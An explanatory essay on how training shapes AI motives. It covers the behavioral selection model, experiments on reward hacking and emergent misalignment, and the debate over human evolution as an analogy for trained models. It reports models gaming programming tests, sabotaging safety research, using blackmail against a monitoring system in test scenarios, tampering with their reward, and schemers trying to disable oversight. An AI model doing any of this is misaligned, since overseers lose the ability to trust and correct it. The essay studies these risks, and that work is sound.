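*The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, applies reasoning about selection to the motives of AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, describes the model in terms of "cognitive patterns" that influence what an AI system does, such as a desire for high scores. In this model, a pattern is more likely to influence the system after release if it effectively leads to actions in training that cause training to strengthen that pattern.

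If a cognitive pattern contributes to a rewarded answer, a gradient step can strengthen the weights behind it, so the argument doesn't require patterns to reproduce. It is therefore compatible with ordinary reinforcement learning, although the difficulty of saying where one pattern ends and another begins still applies.

Three kinds of motive fit the model particularly well:

| Motive | Why it leads to rewarded behaviour | What it may lead to after release |
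|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The system wants reward, or influence after release, for its own sake | New and inventive ways of obtaining reward |
| Scheming | The system wants power for some long-term goal, and has to do well in training to get it | Attempts to disable oversight or take control |
| A kludge | The system wants a collection of things that paid off in training, such as passing tests and pleasing users | The same habits, with little ability to pursue unfamiliar plans |

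All three can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose that cheating on a programming test earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0. A motive that leads to cheating every time earns 1 on average, and one that leads to it nine times in ten earns 0.9, so training will favour the first. But a schemer that always cheats has no advantage over a kludge that always cheats, because both earn 1. The same ambiguity arose with the coin and the end of the level, except that here the competing explanations are motives instead of places.

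The model is therefore more useful for ruling out motives than for choosing among those that remain. Knowing which variations arise most easily could help with that choice. For instance, a simple liking for passed tests might arise more easily than a long-term plan that makes passing tests useful. This is a guess, and it could become less reliable as systems get better at planning.

The follow-up also concedes that the model omits important influences. A system might change its motives by thinking about them, and this could be the main influence. Systems that remember past work and communicate with one another might also develop motives through something like culture, in which case what training selected would be only a starting point.

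### Reward hacking with and without permission

The best available test of these ideas is to reward the same behaviour in different contexts. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). As Jose and Stastny describe it, language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

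The distinction between selection of and selection for suggests an explanation. When a model cheats against its developers' wishes, each rewarded answer is both a successful hack and an act of disobedience, so training may strengthen both tendencies. If the developers permit the hack, it is no longer disobedient, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen disobedience, even though the reward formula is the same.

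Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment in simulated conversations and in two stories, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

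A reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models and found consistent cheating but inconsistent broader misalignment. Among the most misaligned models whose instructions described the hacks during training, average misalignment was only 4.0% to 6.4%, and most of it came from one or two tests. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, showed little increase.

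They also found no clear benefit from permitting cheating. On the blackmail and colleague tests, misalignment was highest in models whose instructions encouraged or allowed cheating. But this comparison used one small model, with a single run for each of six instructions. They also later thought that its penalty for moving away from the starting model might have reduced emergent misalignment. The result is a reason for caution about inoculation prompting, but Jose and Stastny's comparison, with five runs per condition, is stronger evidence.

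Permission may also affect when a model cheats. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models, of about seven and eight billion parameters, that cheated almost every time when their training instructions pointed to a loophole. Cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed that instruction. The models seem to have learned to cheat in response to the instruction rather than in general. This might be safer in ordinary use, but someone could probably bring the cheating back by restoring the instruction.

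These experiments support the behavioural selection model's claim that similar behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour elsewhere, depending on what causes it. But the behavioural selection model could not have predicted the difference from rewards alone, because cheating earned the same reward with and without permission. The prediction would also have required knowing how the trained models interpreted the instructions and which traits they already associated with cheating. The experiments also do not show that the misaligned models had any particular one of the three motives.

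Jose and Stastny tried to change those associations before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find and repair weaknesses in tests. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged in debate, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them.

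The documents about consequentialism had worked as intended, perhaps because they created a new association, whereas those about helpful hacking had to overcome an old one, which the model had presumably learned from far more text. Jose and Stastny suspect that writing so much about hacking also strengthened its existing link with misalignment. They tested only one model and about 200 million tokens of documents, so a larger or better-designed set might succeed. But a model's favourable opinion of a behaviour poorly predicted what else would spread when training rewarded that behaviour.

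## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained models

The agent that ran past the coin had learned a goal that its reward formula did not contain. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect the same thing to happen on a larger scale, and the precedent they cite most often is the human species. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection kept the genes of ancestors who reproduced successfully.
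2. The people it produced want many other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, and pursue them even when this doesn't help them reproduce.
3. Training similarly keeps changes to a network that improve its score.
4. Trained models may therefore come to want something other than a high score.

The outer objective is the standard that determines which results a process favors, such as reproductive success or reward. The inner objective is whatever the resulting person or model pursues.

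### Two versions of the argument

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a technical version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered networks that search through possible plans and choose the ones that do best by an internal standard. This standard may favor the same plans as the training objective throughout training, then favor different ones later. Humans were one of their examples, since evolution produced brains that make their own plans.

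Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this could happen, and they noted a difference between the two cases. Early humans couldn't see DNA or learn how their actions affected its spread. A brain that aimed at genetic success would have needed an inborn description of it, whereas pain and food are directly related to sensory input.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use evolution to challenge the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as arguing that knowing evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other conditions, just as it would have been hard to predict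 that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI system that doesn't care about people would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends. The human case is evidence about whether goals will differ from the outer objective, but not about whether the difference would be fatal.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to betray. But it also shows how to restate the argument without assigning evolution goals, by treating evolution as a loss function that humans do not try to minimise.

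### A genome that builds a learner

A more serious objection is that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, by changing genomes, which build brains that then learn for decades. Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that will act.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, therefore prefers another comparison, in which the genome corresponds to the code for training a network, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained network. Evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm for human-level AI themselves, because learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take too long to run for an automated search to test very many. He expects it to be very difficult to give AI systems the right goals whether people or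 an automated search designs the algorithm, and says he has no idea which would be safer.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. When the person dies, what they learned is lost unless they passed it on. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and that AI developers have no reason to recreate these conditions. He cites MAML, the method for finding good starting weights, which used only 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learning as for the outer search.

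Pope also disputes the argument's comparison between the change from ancestral to modern life and the coin experiment, which put one trained system in two environments. People who love ice cream grew up with it, and their brains learned from eating it, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. This is a good point about particular tastes, but it applies less well to the inborn liking for sweetness, which already existed when diets changed.

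How much the objection matters depends on how much of the human mind is learned. In the discussion that CuriousApe11 started, Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He contrasted this view with that of Steven Pinker and others, who give learning a smaller role, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to them. If our motives are mostly inborn, evolution shaped them fairly directly, and the human case is a better guide to training.

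### Whether reward becomes the aim

If lifetime learning is the better comparison, the outer objective is the reward signal in the brain. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such a signal shapes a learner without becoming what the learner wants. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the signal strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly comes to want pizza and company. By the same reasoning, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot should learn to recognise rubbish and pick it up, but it has no particular reason to want the button pressed.

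Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Some people argue that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic success but did not produce people who aim at it.

Turner relies on the same precedent as Yudkowsky and Soares, and agrees with them that selection for one thing can produce a desire for another. But Turner expects trained models to want things that regularly accompanied reward in training, which developers can influence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect that what the models want will be very hard to predict.

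Turner limits his claim to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that explicitly predict the reward from each possible plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction.

In a follow-up on his TurnTrout website, Turner keeps his main claims but withdraws one argument, which assumed that an agent would form other goals before it learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce them.

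Turner also argues that cheating on tests is weak evidence of reward-seeking, since a model can find an unintended way to finish a task without aiming for the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that models rarely pursue the signal itself. Claude rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This shows that tampering was rare, but not what goals the model had in the other trials. Turner adds that even when a model writes about getting "higher reward", it may only mean doing well.

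### What the argument needs

Pope concludes that we should stop citing human evolution in forecasts once we understand why it went as it did and see that training works differently. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses land mines as hubcaps, and argues that other manufacturers would learn nothing from the explosions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. One counter-reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay is that evolution and training have completely different causal structures.

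Both positions depend on which part of evolution caused human desires to diverge from reproductive success. If the cause was the genome, human evolution is weak evidence about gradient descent. But the cause may be something the two processes share, since both evaluate a system by its behaviour and leave open what inside the system produces it.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this similarity in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, writing that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters". Gradient descent isn't blind in the biologists' sense, but it calculates its changes from a score that depends on outputs.

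A small example shows why guidance doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model's tendency to give an answer is the sum of two weights, *a*, which counts only if the answer is true, and *b*, which counts only if the user will like it. In training, every answer is both true and liked, and the desired tendency is 1, so the loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)². The weights start at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. The slope of the loss is −0.4 for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until they reach 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is then zero, but the model has a tendency of 0.7 to give a false answer the user will like and only 0.3 to give a true answer the user won't like.

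Random mutation and selection would also stop improving once the weights added up to 1, perhaps at a different combination. Neither method inherently favors *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If developers add unwelcome truths with a target of 1 and welcome falsehoods with a target of 0, both methods can find that solution, though gradient descent will usually find it faster.

This supports Pope's reply about ice cream in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). The ancestral environment contained no ice cream, so evolution couldn't select against a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. But they can do so only in situations that they include in training and can judge correctly. If they can't tell a falsehood they like from the truth, they will train the model towards the wrong target.

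### Blindness and the narrow genome

The human case combines several claims, and some of them carry over to gradient descent much better than others.

| Claim about human evolution | What it depends on | Does it apply to gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Different inner objectives could do equally well | Judging by behaviour alone | Yes |
| Desires outlasted the conditions that favoured them | Conditions changing faster than the desires | Yes, if the weights stay fixed after release |
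| Improvements had to wait for a lucky mutation | Blind variation | Mostly no |
| Genes could supply only rough guides, such as a taste for sweetness | The narrow genome | No |
| Nobody could aim at genetic success, because nobody had the concept | The narrow genome and what ancestors could observe | Not for language models |
| Abilities grew suddenly once people could pass on learning | The loss of learning at death | Mostly no |

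The first two claims are enough to support the modest conclusion that a trained model may have a goal other than a high score. Whether variation is blind matters more for how long a bad tendency lasts. If the tendency lowers the score in training, gradient descent can weaken it at once, while a breeder has to wait for a suitable variant to appear.

The human genome can pass on only a limited amount of information. Yudkowsky and Soares put its capacity at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much.

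Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this difference matters, but think it makes the problem worse. Our ancestors benefited from seeming friendly and honest. A few genes can't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make people seem like good friends was often to make them good friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns, so it relies less on such shortcuts.

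*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a winter 2025–26 online reply to the book, draws the opposite lesson from the same difference. It argues that a genome cannot represent what people want from a companion animal, whereas language models can represent such ideas in detail, and training can connect them to behaviour. Both arguments are plausible. A network that can hold a detailed guide to lying can also hold a detailed understanding of honesty, so greater capacity widens the range of possible inner objectives, but we can't infer from it which one training will find.

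The reply's main comparison, like Boudry and Friederich's, is with dogs. A comment on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* similarly likens training to artificial selection, and calls this good news because training need not copy human values, which include ambition and a desire for dominance. But the reply acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring. Superintelligent dogs might replace their human owners and fill the world with ideal ones. Good behaviour under a breeder's supervision doesn't show what an animal would do with much greater abilities.

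Lifetime learning also has limits as a comparison. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early primates predicted one another by using their own brains as a model. This would explain why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. A network doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't develop empathy this way. It can learn to predict kind remarks without becoming kind, much as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. The 2025–26 reply adds that recent rewards rarely change a person's character as broadly as emergent misalignment changes a model's behaviour.

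### Where the human case is closest

Whether a training procedure resembles human evolution in the relevant way depends on whether it shapes a learner or the finished network.

| Procedure | What it changes or selects | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, including reinforcement learning | The weights that produce behaviour | Learning within a lifetime |
| Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies on weights | The same weights, by blind variation | Evolution without a genome in between |
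| Evolution of starting weights | A learner whose later learning is lost | Genetic evolution before culture |
| Population-based training | Settings, learned weights and sometimes internal rewards | Evolution of drives, with learning inherited |
| Distillation | A student's match to its teacher's outputs | Culture |
| Developers' choice of training methods | Code, data and rewards for the next model | Selection of genomes, but by people who can edit them |

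Evolution of starting weights has the same two levels as human evolution, selection and learning. But in the wave-fitting test described earlier, each network took only five learning steps, compared with Pope's figure of 1.2 billion for a person, so learning had far less opportunity to create goals that selection hadn't shaped.

The game-playing agents with evolved internal rewards are a better model of human drives. If the game changed so that capturing flags no longer helped a team win, the agents might keep capturing them, as people keep seeking sweet food when it no longer helps them reproduce. Unlike human children, however, copies of these agents also inherited what the originals had learned.

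Distillation has the same ambiguity as ordinary training, because a student model can match its teacher's answers for different reasons. A company that trains each new model from scratch comes closer to selecting genomes. If it keeps whichever combination of code, data and rewards produces the highest test scores, it may keep one that produces models whose goal is to pass tests, even though nobody wrote that goal into the code. Unlike evolution, the company can examine the models and change the combination before the next run.

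The human case could also become more relevant after training. A language model with fixed weights can learn from what it reads during a conversation. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a learning algorithm in this limited sense. This learning is usually lost when the conversation ends. But if a system keeps notes for months and passes them to other systems, its goals may come partly from experience that was not scored during training, as human goals come partly from culture.

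Evolution strategies and GRPO can train the same network on the same reward, so comparing them can test how much blind variation matters. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with short answers, only the network trained with GRPO hacked the reward. One would expect the opposite if blind variation were the main source of unwanted goals, though the experiment measured behaviour, not motives.
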